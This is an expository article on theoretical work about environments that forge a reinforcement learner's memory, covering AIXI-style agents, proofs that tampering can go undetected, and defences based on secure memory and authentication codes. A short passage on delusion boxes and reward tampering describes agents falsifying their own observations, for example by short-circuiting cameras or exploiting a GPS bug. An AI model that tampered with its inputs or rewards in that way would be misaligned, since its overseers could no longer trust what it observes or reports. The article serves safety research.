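# Memory tampering and delusion in reinforcement learners: what happens to an agent's beliefs when the environment can rewrite its history

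## Learning agents, their histories and two kinds of delusion

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and part of the response is a number called the reward, which the agent tries to maximize over time. Theorists also study ideal agents with unlimited computing power, because these mark the limit of what any learner could achieve. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Such an agent forms all its beliefs about the world from its record of what it has done and seen, and the theory assumes that nothing can alter that record.

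Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped that assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012). A real machine stores its memory on physical hardware, which accidents and other agents can alter. They therefore let the environment write to the agent's memory and asked what the agent would then believe and do. Some of their results are proved theorems, while others are supported by arguments short of proof.

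### Actions, observations and beliefs

At each step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$ from a set $\mathcal{O}$. Orseau and Ring write this pair as $ao_t$, the history through step $t$ as $ao_{1:t}$, and the history before step $t$ as $ao_{\prec t}$. A policy $\pi$ maps a history to the next action.

An environment, in the simplest version of the model, is a computer program $q$ without any randomness. Given the actions so far, it prints the observations so far: $o_{1:t} = q(a_{1:t})$. The agent does not know which program it faces. It begins with a weight $w_q$ between 0 and 1 for every program it considers possible, and these weights add up to at most 1. As the history grows, the agent throws out each program whose output disagrees with what it observed. The survivors, which Orseau and Ring call the consistent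 environments, form the set $Q_t$, and the probability of the observations given the actions is the weight that remains:

$$\rho(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) := \sum_{q \in Q_t} w_q$$

This $\rho$ is the environment mixture, the agent's prior belief. The probability of a further observation is the value of $\rho$ after that observation divided by its value before.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, describe the general case, in which environments may involve chance. The agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each environment's prior weight by the probability of the observations under that environment, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Any record has a probability of 1 or 0 under a deterministic program, so for such programs the agent only has to eliminate those that don't match the record and rescale the weights of the rest.

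For example, suppose each action and observation is either 0 or 1, and the agent considers three environments. The constant environment always returns 0 and has weight 1/2. The copying environment returns the agent's own action, and the reversing environment returns the opposite; each has weight 1/4. The agent takes action 0 and observes 0. The reversing environment would have returned 1, so the agent rules it out, and $\rho$ falls from 1 to 3/4. After rescaling, the agent gives the constant environment a probability of 2/3 and the copying environment 1/3. If it then takes action 1 and observes 1, only the copying environment remains.

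### Three agents with one value function

To choose an action, the agent needs a measure of how good each action is. Orseau and Ring use one formula for all their agents:

$$V(ao_{\prec t}, a_t) := \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{\prec t}a_t)\left[\gamma_t\, u(ao_{1:t}) + \max_{a_{t+1}} V(ao_{1:t}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

The left side is the value of taking action $a_t$ after the history $ao_{\prec t}$. The sum runs over every possible next observation, each weighted by its probability under the mixture. Inside the brackets, $u(ao_{1:t})$ is the utility of the history once $a_t$ and that observation are added, and $\gamma_t$, the horizon function, sets how much step $t$ counts. The $\gamma_t$ must have a finite sum, or the total value might be infinite. The last term is the value of the best action at the next step, computed by the same formula from the extended history. Applying the formula through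 to the end of the horizon amounts to planning over every possible future. The agent takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties by a fixed alphabetical order, so the same history always leads to the same action.

What separates the agents is the utility function $u$. For the reinforcement-learning agent, utility is the reward, which the agent reads off its latest observation: $u(ao_{1:t}) = r(o_t)$. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 whenever the latest observation is the one to which the mixture gave the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. The knowledge-seeking agent has utility $-\rho(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$. It gains by making $\rho$ small, and $\rho$ shrinks only when environments drop out, so this agent looks for actions whose results will rule out as much as possible. (Strictly, $-\rho$ lies outside the range from 0 to 1 that the paper sets for utilities. Adding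 1 to it repairs this and changes no choice.)

In the toy case, the three differ after the first step, when the constant and copying environments remain. Action 0 would produce a 0 in either environment, while action 1 would produce a 0 in the constant environment and a 1 in the copying one.

- The knowledge-seeking agent takes action 1, since either result settles the matter.
- The prediction-seeking agent takes action 0, and keeps taking it, because it can then never guess wrong. It never finds out which environment it is in.
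- The reinforcement-learning agent's choice depends on what pays. If the reward comes with a 1, it takes action 1 for the one-in-three chance; if the reward comes with a 0, it stays with action 0.

Orseau proposed the knowledge seeker in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as a midpoint between pure prediction and AIXI. The agent needs no teacher to give it rewards, and Orseau proved that it learns its environment for a class of horizon functions, though only in deterministic environments. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI safety, he conceded that this agent may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television for ever. Aslanides (2016) simulated these agents in small grid worlds in *AIXIJS*. Agents of the 2011 type got stuck on a source of noise and stopped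 exploring, while a later type, from Orseau and colleagues' *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), explored normally. The results on memory compare the three agents in deterministic environments, where this flaw does not arise.

### AIXI

AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with a particular choice of prior weights that favours simple environments. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed reference computer print it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has no description much shorter than itself.

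AIXI gives an environment $q$ the weight $2^{-K(q)}$, where $K(q)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), write the same idea as a sum of $2^{-|q|}$ over all consistent programs, where $|q|$ is the program's length. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), give the current definition both as a weighted sum over environments and as a sum over programs, and the two agree up to a constant factor. Their version also covers environments that involve chance, if some program can approximate the probabilities ever more closely from below.

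The agent's prior depends on the reference computer. Changing the computer shifts $K$ by at most a constant, but Aslanides still lists poor performance under certain priors among AIXI's known flaws, along with insufficient exploration. No one can run AIXI, because its formula requires infinite computation. Veness and colleagues built an approximation that can run by using a much smaller family of environments and sampling possible futures instead of going through all of them. AIXI's unlimited computing power is useful for studying memory, though, because if such an agent still cannot tell a false past from a real one, a lack of computing power is not the reason.

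### Where the model assumes a safe memory

No axiom of this model protects the agent's memory, but the notation implies that the memory is never altered. At each step the environment returns only an observation, and the new action-observation pair is added to the end of the history. The value function extends the history in the same way, so the agent plans as if its future self will remember everything it remembers now. Veness and colleagues state a matching condition on probabilities, that an action has no effect on earlier observations. This is common sense about the past, but applying it to a record of the past stored on a disk assumes that the agent's actions can't change what is on the disk.

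Nearly everything in the agent depends on its history. The formulas define the weights of the environments as a function of the history, so the agent in effect recomputes them at every step instead of storing them separately. Even the approximation that runs on ordinary computers begins each planning cycle from the agent's total experience. Changing the history therefore changes the agent's beliefs, even though the rule for forming them stays the same.

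Wyeth and Hutter describe the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' doctrine that the mind is separate from the physical world. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is computing him. Orseau pointed out in the MIRI interview that an agent in the standard model can still predict that a falling anvil will smash its sensors and limbs, because these belong to the environment. But it cannot represent damage to the process that remembers and chooses. On his account, the standard model is safe to use as long as the agent's skull never breaks and its brain is never affected by age, drugs, magnetic fields or too much heat.

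### The 2012 change

Orseau and Ring put the memory within the environment's reach by a single substitution. Let $m_t$ be the memory state at step $t$, that is, whatever the agent's memory contains when it comes to choose. Then

$$m_{t+1} := o_t, \qquad m_1 = \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the empty string. The environment's output no longer joins the memory; it replaces the memory. Each output has the form of an entire history, which Orseau and Ring mark with a dot, $m_t = \dot{ao}_{\prec k}$, to show that it may be false. They use $k$ in place of $t$ because a forged history can be longer or shorter than the real one.

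The word "observation" now has two meanings. The observations recorded inside the memory are still simple symbols, such as 0 and 1, but the environment's actual output $o_t$ is a full record of actions and observations, produced anew at every step. The standard model is the special case in which the environment always returns the old memory with the latest action-observation pair appended. The environment cannot change the agent's program, a restriction that Orseau and Ring adopted to study memory on its own. Their companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removes this restriction and considers agents that the environment computes in full.

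Under their definition, a visible history is true if, at every step, it contains as many pairs as there have been real steps and each memory state begins with the whole of the previous one. Otherwise it is counterfeit. Taken literally, this would count a history as true even if the environment recorded the wrong action every time, as long as it never revised the record afterwards. The purpose of the definition is clear enough that such a history should also count as counterfeit.

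The agents in this first version of the model do not know about the change. They put $m_t$ into the value function in place of the real history, much as people ordinarily act on what they remember. The toy case illustrates the result with a reward maximiser for which a 1 is the reward. Each pair has the form (action, observation).

| Memory state | Contents | Environments still consistent |
|---|---|---|
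| $m_2$ | (0,0) | constant, copying |
| $m_3$ | (0,0) (1,1) | copying |
| $m_4$, unaltered | (0,0) (1,1) (1,1) | copying |
| $m_4$, rewritten | (0,0) (1,0) (0,0) | constant |

After two steps the agent is certain that the environment copies its actions, so it takes action 1 again to collect another 1. If the environment leaves the memory alone, the result is the unaltered $m_4$. If it tampers, it can output the last row, where the second observation has changed from 1 to 0 and the third action is recorded as 0 although the agent took 1. The agent correctly applies the same elimination as before and becomes certain that the environment returns 0 whatever the agent does. It no longer has any reason to try action 1, even though that action had just returned 1. The altered memory has the right number of pairs and contains no trace of the earlier belief.

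### False observations and false records

An agent can also have false beliefs about the world when its memory is intact. Ring and Orseau had studied that case a year earlier with the delusion box, a device that lets the agent set its own observations, including its rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, collect more everyday examples, most of them hypothetical. A surveillance system rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras so that it observes no crime. A self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination. In each case, the agent's history accurately records the observations it received, but those observations misrepresent the world.

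An accurate record of false observations is still evidence. It contains the action after which the cameras went dark, along with all the earlier footage. In the delusion box, the program that the agent gives the box is part of the agent's action, so the history includes the instruction that produced the false input. A hypothesis such as "the street is as it was, and the camera is broken" is one more environment in the mixture, and it can gain weight by Bayes' rule like any other. The agent may still fail to detect the deception. If a false feed is flawless from the first step, the history contains no evidence against it, but only because that evidence never arrived, not because it was removed.

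Memory tampering removes evidence the agent already had. In the toy case, the agent had made a decisive observation, the 1 that followed action 1, and the environment later erased it. The environment can also forge the actions in the record, so the agent can lose knowledge of what it did as well as what it saw. Everitt and Hutter make a related distinction in their model, between corrupted observations and influences that reach the agent in other ways, such as damage to its internals. Orseau and Ring mention human cases of the second kind, both accidental (amnesia after a car crash) and deliberate (memories planted by hypnosis or suggestion).

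In the 2012 model, the memory state is the environment's latest output, so a forged past is formally a very long false observation. The two kinds of delusion still differ, because the agent can compare an ordinary false observation with all its earlier ones, whereas a forged memory state has overwritten everything the agent could have compared it with. The agent keeps only its policy, which the environment in this model cannot rewrite.

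## How an environment can counterfeit a history without contradiction

Since the environment cannot change the policy, the agent can use the policy to check its memory. At each point in the record, it compares the recorded action with the one its policy would have chosen given the record so far. Orseau and Ring prove that this check exposes some forgeries, but also that an environment can keep tampering for as long as it runs and always return a record that passes.

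### Histories the agent can reject

The agent cannot apply the definition of a true history itself, because it no longer has the earlier memory states and, without a clock, does not know how many steps have passed. Policy-consistency refers to nothing outside the record. A record of $n$ pairs is policy-consistent if

$$\dot{a}_i = \pi(\dot{ao}_{\prec i}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n,$$

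that is, if every recorded action is the one the policy would choose after the recorded pairs before it. To count how often the environment tampers, Orseau and Ring also define a modification. One occurs between two consecutive memory states whenever the later state does not begin with the whole of the earlier one.

By Theorem 1, some visible histories are provably counterfeit. Suppose the $i$-th recorded action differs from the one the policy gives for the first $i-1$ recorded pairs. If the history were true, those pairs would be exactly what the agent had in memory when it chose its $i$-th action. The policy is deterministic, so the recorded action would be the one the policy gives. It isn't, so the history is not true.

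The rewritten memory in the toy case, (0,0) (1,0) (0,0), passes this check only because the environment altered the third action as well as the second observation. After (0,0) (1,0), only the constant environment remains possible, so no action can earn reward and the alphabetical tie-break picks action 0. If the environment had changed only the observation, the record would have been (0,0) (1,0) (1,0), which fails the check because the agent never takes action 1 after (0,0) (1,0). So the check can catch a false observation as well as a false action, provided the observation would have changed a later choice.

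A failed check proves that the history is counterfeit only if the agent's policy is deterministic and has never changed, and even then a counterfeit history can pass. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent that acts at random could verify its record. They also point out that if the environment could rewrite the agent's code, the agent could no longer check that its past actions were its own, since it may have been running a different program then.

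The agents in the first version of the model don't run the check, and updating their beliefs doesn't do it either. The mixture weighs environments by the observations they return, given the actions, so a recorded action that the agent would never take doesn't lower any environment's weight. (Ortega's (2026) model in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* explicitly includes the same rule, that an agent's own actions are not evidence.) The agent can therefore keep acting on a record that is provably false.

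### Tampering that always passes

Theorem 1 suggests a possible defence. If an agent behaves in a complex enough way, perhaps no environment could forge a long record of its behaviour without a mistake somewhere. Theorem 2 rules this out for every deterministic policy. The proof constructs an environment that works in cycles, with $N$ an even number greater than 2:

1. Start from a policy-consistent memory. The empty memory qualifies.
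2. For $N$ steps, act like an ordinary environment and add each new pair to the record. The observations can be anything.
3. Remove the last $N/2$ pairs.
4. Change the observation in the last pair that remains.
5. Go back to step 2.

Nothing in a cycle can break policy-consistency. While the record grows, each new action is the policy's response to the memory as it then stands, so adding that action keeps the record consistent. Cutting off the end leaves the earlier actions and everything they depended on. Changing the last observation also keeps the record consistent, because the check compares each action with the pairs before it, and the last observation comes after every recorded action. The next action is the first that depends on the altered observation, and it will be consistent too because the agent will choose it with that observation already in memory.

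This is also why complex behaviour does not protect the agent. The environment can change the last observation without knowing the agent's policy, because the agent's own next actions will be consistent with the false record. If it changed an observation in the middle of the record, it would have to know what the agent would have done afterwards and rewrite the recorded actions that follow to match.

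Suppose $N = 4$ and the environment makes the cut in its reply to every fourth action. In the table, $p_i$ is the pair from real step $i$, and a star marks a pair whose observation the environment has changed.

| After real step | Memory state | Modifications so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $p_1\; p_2\; p_3$ | 0 |
| 4 | $p_1\; p_2^*$ | 1 |
| 7 | $p_1\; p_2^*\; p_5\; p_6\; p_7$ | 1 |
| 8 | $p_1\; p_2^*\; p_5\; p_6^*$ | 2 |
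| 12 | $p_1\; p_2^*\; p_5\; p_6^*\; p_9\; p_{10}^*$ | 3 |

With $N = 4$, after 100 real steps the memory holds about 50 pairs, and the environment has modified it about 25 times. Half of the 50 recorded observations are false, so only 25 of the 100 real observations survive unchanged. After $t$ steps, the memory holds about $t/2$ pairs and has been modified about $t/N$ times, so a larger $N$ makes the tampering rarer. The subscripts printed in the proof cut one pair fewer per cycle than "half of $N$", which would leave about 75 pairs in the example, with the same number of modifications. The theorem holds either way.

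Orseau and Ring write the number of modifications as $O(t)$, which is only an upper bound, and a trivial one, since the environment can modify the memory at most once per step. Their construction shows the stronger result that the number of modifications can grow in proportion to $t$ while the record also grows in proportion to $t$ and never contradicts the policy. However, the record falls further and further behind the real step count, so a reliable clock would expose this particular environment, though forgeries of the right length are a separate problem.

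They also observe that the environment may get more information out of the agent than the agent can detect. In the example, the environment has seen 100 actions, of which the agent remembers 50. The environment can show the agent one observation, see how it responds, then restore its earlier memory and try a different observation. A deterministic agent always responds the same way from the same memory state, so these trials gradually reveal its policy. The agent remembers only the branch that the environment keeps.

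### What forged evidence does to belief

The effect on belief is easier to see in a learner that takes no actions and only predicts coin tosses. Suppose it assigns a prior weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it lands heads 10% of the time. The record contains no actions for the policy check to compare, so any rewriting passes.

The coin is in fact the 90% one, and the first five tosses all come up heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 9, so the learner now has odds of $9^5$, or 59,049, to 1 on the correct hypothesis. Then the environment rewrites the five heads as five tails. Bayes' rule gives the wrong hypothesis a posterior probability of

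$$\frac{\tfrac12 (0.9)^5}{\tfrac12 (0.9)^5 + \tfrac12 (0.1)^5} = \frac{59049}{59050}.$$

The learner is exactly as confident as before, but in the opposite conclusion. Its reasoning contains no error. Five tails in a row would be strong evidence for the 10% coin if they had happened, because a 90% coin produces them only once in 100,000 attempts.

The environment in Theorem 2 tampers less aggressively. With $N = 4$, it leaves half of the record untouched and reverses the other half, turning heads into tails and tails into heads. Heads make up 90% of the untouched half and 10% of the altered half, so they make up about half of the whole record. The evidence for the two hypotheses then rises and falls without any trend, and the learner keeps switching between them and never settles.

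The environment can also mislead the learner without writing anything false, by leaving out every toss that lands heads. After 50 tosses of the 90% coin, the record will contain five tails on average, and with exactly five the learner reaches the same 59049/59050. All five tosses really came up tails. By the letter of the definition, the environment has made no modifications, because when it leaves out a toss, the new memory state is the same as the old one and so trivially begins with it. The history is counterfeit only because tosses are missing from it. Counting modifications can therefore understate how far an environment has misled an agent.

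### Why the convergence guarantee fails

A Bayesian learner can normally expect to recover from bad luck. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, gives the standard guarantee. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $w_\mu$ its prior weight and $\rho$ the mixture. For sequences without actions, and for every $n$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{o} \big(\mu(o \mid o_{\prec t}) - \rho(o \mid o_{\prec t})\big)^2\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

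The inner sum is the squared prediction error at step $t$, taken over every possible next observation $o$, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the histories that $\mu$ might produce. The total expected squared error, even over an unlimited number of steps, is at most the logarithm of one over the true environment's prior weight. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero, and the learner's predictions approach the true probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) warns that an unlikely run of observations can still push the mixture far from the truth, which is why the guarantee concerns the average.

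For the coin, the bound is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The learner first gives heads a probability of 1/2 when the true probability is 0.9, so its squared error, summed over both outcomes, is 0.32. The expected error is about 0.12 at the second toss and 0.07 at the third, and the total never reaches 0.69.

With the false record of five tails, the learner gives heads a probability of about 0.1, and its squared error is about 1.28. This single error exceeds the guarantee's bound on the total error over all time. If the environment returns the same five tails after every toss, the error stays at about 1.28 per prediction, and the total after 100 predictions is about 128.

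The proof shows which step breaks. The mixture includes the true environment as one of its terms, so $\rho(o_{1:n})$ is at least $w_\mu\,\mu(o_{1:n})$, and the logarithm of $\mu(o_{1:n})/\rho(o_{1:n})$ can never exceed $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. That logarithm then splits into one term per step:

$$\ln \frac{\mu(o_{1:n})}{\rho(o_{1:n})} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{\mu(o_t \mid o_{\prec t})}{\rho(o_t \mid o_{\prec t})}.$$

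The expected value of each term is at least the expected squared error at that step, which gives the bound. The splitting works because each conditional probability is a ratio, such as $\rho(o_{1:t})/\rho(o_{\prec t})$, and when the ratios are multiplied, everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator. This cancellation requires the history at each step to be the previous history plus one new observation.

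The guarantee has two premises: the true environment has positive weight in the mixture, and the histories the learner predicts from form a single growing sequence generated by that environment. Tampering with the coin record doesn't affect the first premise, since the 90% coin still has its prior weight of 1/2, but it violates the second. If the environment cuts or rewrites the record, the history at one step is not the start of the history at the next, so the ratios no longer cancel and nothing limits the total error.

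The second premise can also fail while the record grows normally. Suppose the environment records the opposite of every toss and never changes an entry afterwards. The learner then has one growing sequence that looks exactly like the output of the 10% coin, so it becomes certain of the 10% coin. The guarantee still applies, but it now ensures convergence to the process that produced the record.

A single forgery does less harm if the environment then leaves the memory alone. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a version of the bound for a learner with a given history, in which the expected future error is at most the logarithm of one over the true environment's current posterior weight. After the five false tails, the true coin has a posterior of 1/59050, so the expected remaining error is at most $\ln 59050$, or about 11. In practice the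 learner recovers fairly quickly, because each new head cancels one false tail and the odds return to even after about six untampered tosses on average. This relies on the tosses being independent. If the future depends on the past, the world continues from what really happened, so even the correct hypothesis will predict badly when the learner applies it to a false past.

A false observation can do more damage in a deterministic environment. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns by elimination, so one false observation can rule out the true program. That program's posterior weight is then zero, and the logarithm of one over zero is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. This happened to the copying environment in the toy case, and no amount of accurate data can restore it while the pair (1,0) stays in memory.

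AIXI itself has some room to recover because it considers every computable environment, including a program that copies the agent's actions except at step 2, where it returns 0. This program is longer than plain copying and so has a lower weight, but it fits the forged record and predicts the future correctly. Each extra bit in its length adds about 0.69 to the bound, so one forgery raises the bound by a tolerable amount. If the environment keeps adding forgeries with no simple pattern, however, the list of exceptions grows and the bound keeps rising. Recovery is also harder for an agent that acts, because it learns only about the actions it takes, and a forgery may have removed its reason to take the informative one.

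An outside observer with a safe copy of every memory state would not have this problem, but the agent has only the latest state. For the observer, the successive states are outputs of the environment that form one growing sequence, and a Bayesian who considered memory-modifying environments could learn to predict them.

### Kinds of tampering and access to memory

These environments alter the record in different ways, so different things could expose them. The environment in Theorem 2 combines truncation with substitution.

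| Type of environment | Next memory state | Possible sign of tampering in the record | Extra protection if the agent can store data safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncating | An earlier part of the record | None, though the record is too short | A count of real steps |
| Substituting | A record with some entries changed | A later action that does not fit the changed entries | A code computed from the original entries |
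| Replacing | An entirely invented record | An action anywhere that the policy would not choose | A code that the invented record lacks |
| Repeating | The same state at every step | None | A count of real steps |

Orseau and Ring think the environment can influence the agent more effectively by replacing its whole memory than by cutting it. To do this, the environment needs a complete set of actions that fit the invented observations. It can calculate these actions if it can predict the agent's policy. Otherwise, it can reset the memory to empty, give the agent the invented observations one at a time, and keep the actions that result. This second method takes one real step for every invented pair of action and observation, so the finished record is too short for the time that has passed.

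The simplest example is Orseau and Ring's "static" environment, which always returns the same memory state, whatever the agent does. A deterministic agent therefore takes the same action forever, each time as if it were the first. Like the omission of heads, this repetition involves no modifications under their definition, even though the agent retains nothing of what it does.

The last column of the table assumes that the agent can write to memory that the environment leaves alone, which the basic model doesn't provide for. Orseau and Ring say that encryption, the obvious suggestion, could work, at best, only in environments that give the agent some means of modifying its own memory, and many do not. In the static environment, no action affects what the agent will remember. At the opposite extreme, their "copycat" environment fills the memory with only the sequence of the agent's own actions.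 The agent can leave itself any message there, but it learns nothing about the world and has no proof that the message is its own.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a model between these extremes, where the agent's information at each step normally records the past, but an earlier action may have influenced what it contains. This access lets an agent corrupt or protect its own memory. In all these cases, the access depends on the environment, and the agent does not know in advance which environment it is in.

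Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the situation seems hopeless for an agent with no secure storage. He proposes a more realistic case, in which the agent has a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change, and a much larger vulnerable one. The agent keeps secret keys in the secure memory and uses them to compute message authentication codes, which are short tags derived from the data and a key. Anyone who alters the data without the key cannot produce the matching tag, so the codes would expose most substitutions and invented records.

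The keys alone would not stop the environment in Theorem 2. Each old memory state has a tag that is still valid when the environment restores that state. The environment can then supply a different observation as if it were new, and the agent will tag it without detecting the change. To prevent this, the secure memory would also have to hold something that changes over time, such as a count of steps or the latest tag. Hiding how the memory works would protect it even less. In the MIRI interview, Orseau said that obfuscation can only delay someone who wants to tamper with a memory, even in a natural brain.

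## Which agents can be fooled indefinitely

The environment in Theorem 2 leaves the record too short, so an agent that knew how many steps had passed would notice. Orseau and Ring therefore give the agent a reliable watch and ask which false histories are still possible. They call a visible history $m_t = \dot{ao}_{\prec k}$ watch-consistent if $k = t$, so that an agent about to take its $t$-th action has exactly $t-1$ pairs in memory.

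The watch exposes truncation, repetition and memory resets used to collect the agent's responses to invented observations. A forger must now produce a full-length record in which every action after the first false observation is the one the agent's policy would choose. Because the agent never lived through that past, the obvious way to find those actions is to predict them.

Fooling an ideal agent indefinitely is hard because the environment is a computer program, while the agent weighs infinitely many programs against each other, and no program can reproduce that calculation in general. An environment that forges the agent's history can therefore succeed only where the agent's behaviour becomes simple enough to compute. Orseau and Ring make one claim about each of their three agents. They call these claims "statements" and support them with arguments, because proofs would have needed more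 formalism.

### The prediction-seeking agent

According to Statement 1, some environment can modify the prediction-seeking agent's memory infinitely many times while the record stays both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. The construction starts from two ordinary environments, one that always returns the observation 0 and one that always returns 1. Both record the agent's actions truthfully. Solomonoff induction, which predicts using the same preference for simple programs as AIXI, makes fewer than $K(q)$ mistakes in a deterministic environment $q$, so the agent soon predicts perfectly in either environment. Orseau and Ring argue that from some step $T$ on, its actions follow a computable rule in both.

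The fooling environment behaves like the all-zeros world for $T$ steps. Then it switches to the record that the agent would have produced in the all-ones world, and it switches again at every step after that.

| After real step | Record in memory | Next observation the agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | $T$ pairs, every observation 0 | 0 |
| $T+1$ | $T+1$ pairs, every observation 1 | 1 |
| $T+2$ | $T+2$ pairs, every observation 0 | 0 |
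| $T+3$ | $T+3$ pairs, every observation 1 | 1 |

At each switch, the agent moves from near-certainty about one world to near-certainty about the other. Suppose the record holds about a thousand zeros. A program that returns exactly that many zeros and then a one must encode the number, which typically takes ten bits or more, so it has at most about a thousandth of the weight of a program that returns zeros forever. The agent therefore confidently expects another zero. The next record ends in a one, so the forecast was wrong, but the agent never finds out, because when it works out from the new record what it would have forecast at each step, almost all of those forecasts are right.

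The environment has to supply about half of the later actions itself. While the agent is responding to the all-zeros record, the all-ones record also has to grow by one pair, so the environment must work out what the agent would have done if shown that record. It can only do this if the agent's behaviour is computable.

The argument has a gap because the bound on mistakes covers the agent's forecasts, while the forger needs to predict its actions. If both actions lead to almost equally certain observations, the agent may still prefer one by a tiny margin, and that margin depends on a sum that no program can evaluate exactly. Orseau and Ring consider an agent that settles into repeating one action. This is plausible, since repeating a well-tested action is a safe way to keep forecasting correctly, but they don't prove that it happens.

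### The reinforcement-learning agent

Statement 2 is the same claim about the reinforcement-learning agent, and the reason is that such an agent can stop exploring. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI sometimes behaves suboptimally, and extended the result to infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. The key idea of the proof, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) summarise it in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, is that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

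A small example shows how this can happen to an agent that reasons correctly. The action "up" always pays 1/2. The action "down" pays nothing the first time, but the agent gives probability $p$ to the hypothesis that trying it once unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. Staying with "up" is then worth 0.5. Trying "down" once, and going back to "up" if nothing happens, is worth

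$$0.9\left[p + \tfrac12(1-p)\right] = 0.45 + 0.45\,p.$$

This exceeds 0.5 only if $p$ is greater than 1/9. An agent that starts with a lower $p$ takes "up". It receives the expected reward of 1/2, which gives it no information about "down", so $p$ doesn't change and the agent keeps choosing "up".

An agent that repeats one action forever is very easy to predict. Orseau and Ring then reuse the construction from Statement 1. They take two environments in which the agent has settled on one action, wait until it would be predictable in both, and alternate between the two records. The policy check gives little protection here, because once the agent has settled on "up", many observations could be different without changing its actions.

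### The knowledge-seeking agent

In Statement 3, by contrast, Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can modify the knowledge-seeking agent's memory only finitely many times if the record is to stay policy-consistent and watch-consistent.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some program could predict the agent's actions in an ordinary environment $q_1$. Then there is a second environment, $q_2$, that contains this program. $q_2$ returns the same observations as $q_1$ as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and a different observation if the agent does anything else. Since the agent always does as predicted, it never finds out which of the two it is in. But the agent's goal is to eliminate environments, and a single unpredicted action would eliminate one of these, so the agent would take such an action, which contradicts the assumption.

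The agent would not pass up the chance forever. If $q_2$ has a weight of one millionth, that weight stays in the mixture until the agent makes the test. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most a million steps can each remove a millionth or more. Eventually the agent has no better option than to take the unpredicted action. The argument also covers a forger who predicts only on certain occasions, since $q_2$ can differ from $q_1$ only on those occasions.

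The argument relies on Orseau's earlier proof that the knowledge seeker learns its environment, which holds only for a class of horizon functions. It also requires an ordinary history that grows by one pair at a time. A single invented story that the forger keeps extending is such a history, so the contradiction carries over. Orseau's proof does not directly cover a forger who invents a new story at every step, because that produces no growing history.

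Even if Statement 3 is true, it gives the agent only limited protection. It excludes infinitely many forgeries but sets no upper limit that applies to every environment. An environment can contain a table of the agent's responses long enough for a million forgeries, or any other finite number. The environment can also replace the whole record once and add only accurate pairs afterward, and the agent will keep the false beginning permanently.

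### A forgery that requires no prediction

Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the environment might turn the true record into a false one by a mechanical rule, without predicting anything. One such rule is to swap every 0 and 1. They say this swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, so a record that starts with the opposite action must be false. They leave open whether other transformations could work.

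One way to fool the agent indefinitely, for at least some priors, is to swap the observations in its memory and leave the actions alone. Orseau and Ring do not consider this method, but it follows from their definitions. For example, an agent might consider four environments with a weight of 1/4 each, where one always returns 0, one always returns 1, one copies the action and one reverses it. All first actions are equally informative, so the tie-break picks 0. Either observation leaves two possible environments, and action 1 separates them. Only one environment then remains, so the agent has nothing left to learn and takes action 0 from then on. Its actions are therefore 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on in all four environments.

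Suppose the world actually copies the agent's actions. The true record after three steps is (0,0) (1,1) (0,0). Swapping 0 and 1 in the observations gives (0,1) (1,0) (0,1), which has the same length and actions. The environment can alternate between the true and swapped records, making the agent certain at one step that the world copies its actions and at the next that it reverses them.

The trick works whenever each environment has the same weight as its mirror image, the environment that returns the opposite observations. The agent needn't be as easy to predict as it is with only four environments. The knowledge seeker's choices depend only on how much weight remains, so it makes the same choice after a record and after the mirror image of that record. Its real actions fit both records, and the forger can copy them. Simplicity weights over all programs can have this symmetry too. If the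 reference computer reads one extra bit at the start of each program and swaps all the observations when that bit is 1, every environment has exactly the same complexity as its mirror image. Statement 3 is false for a knowledge seeker with such a reference computer, even though nobody can predict what the agent will do. The question remains open for priors without this kind of symmetry.

### How likely a successful forger is

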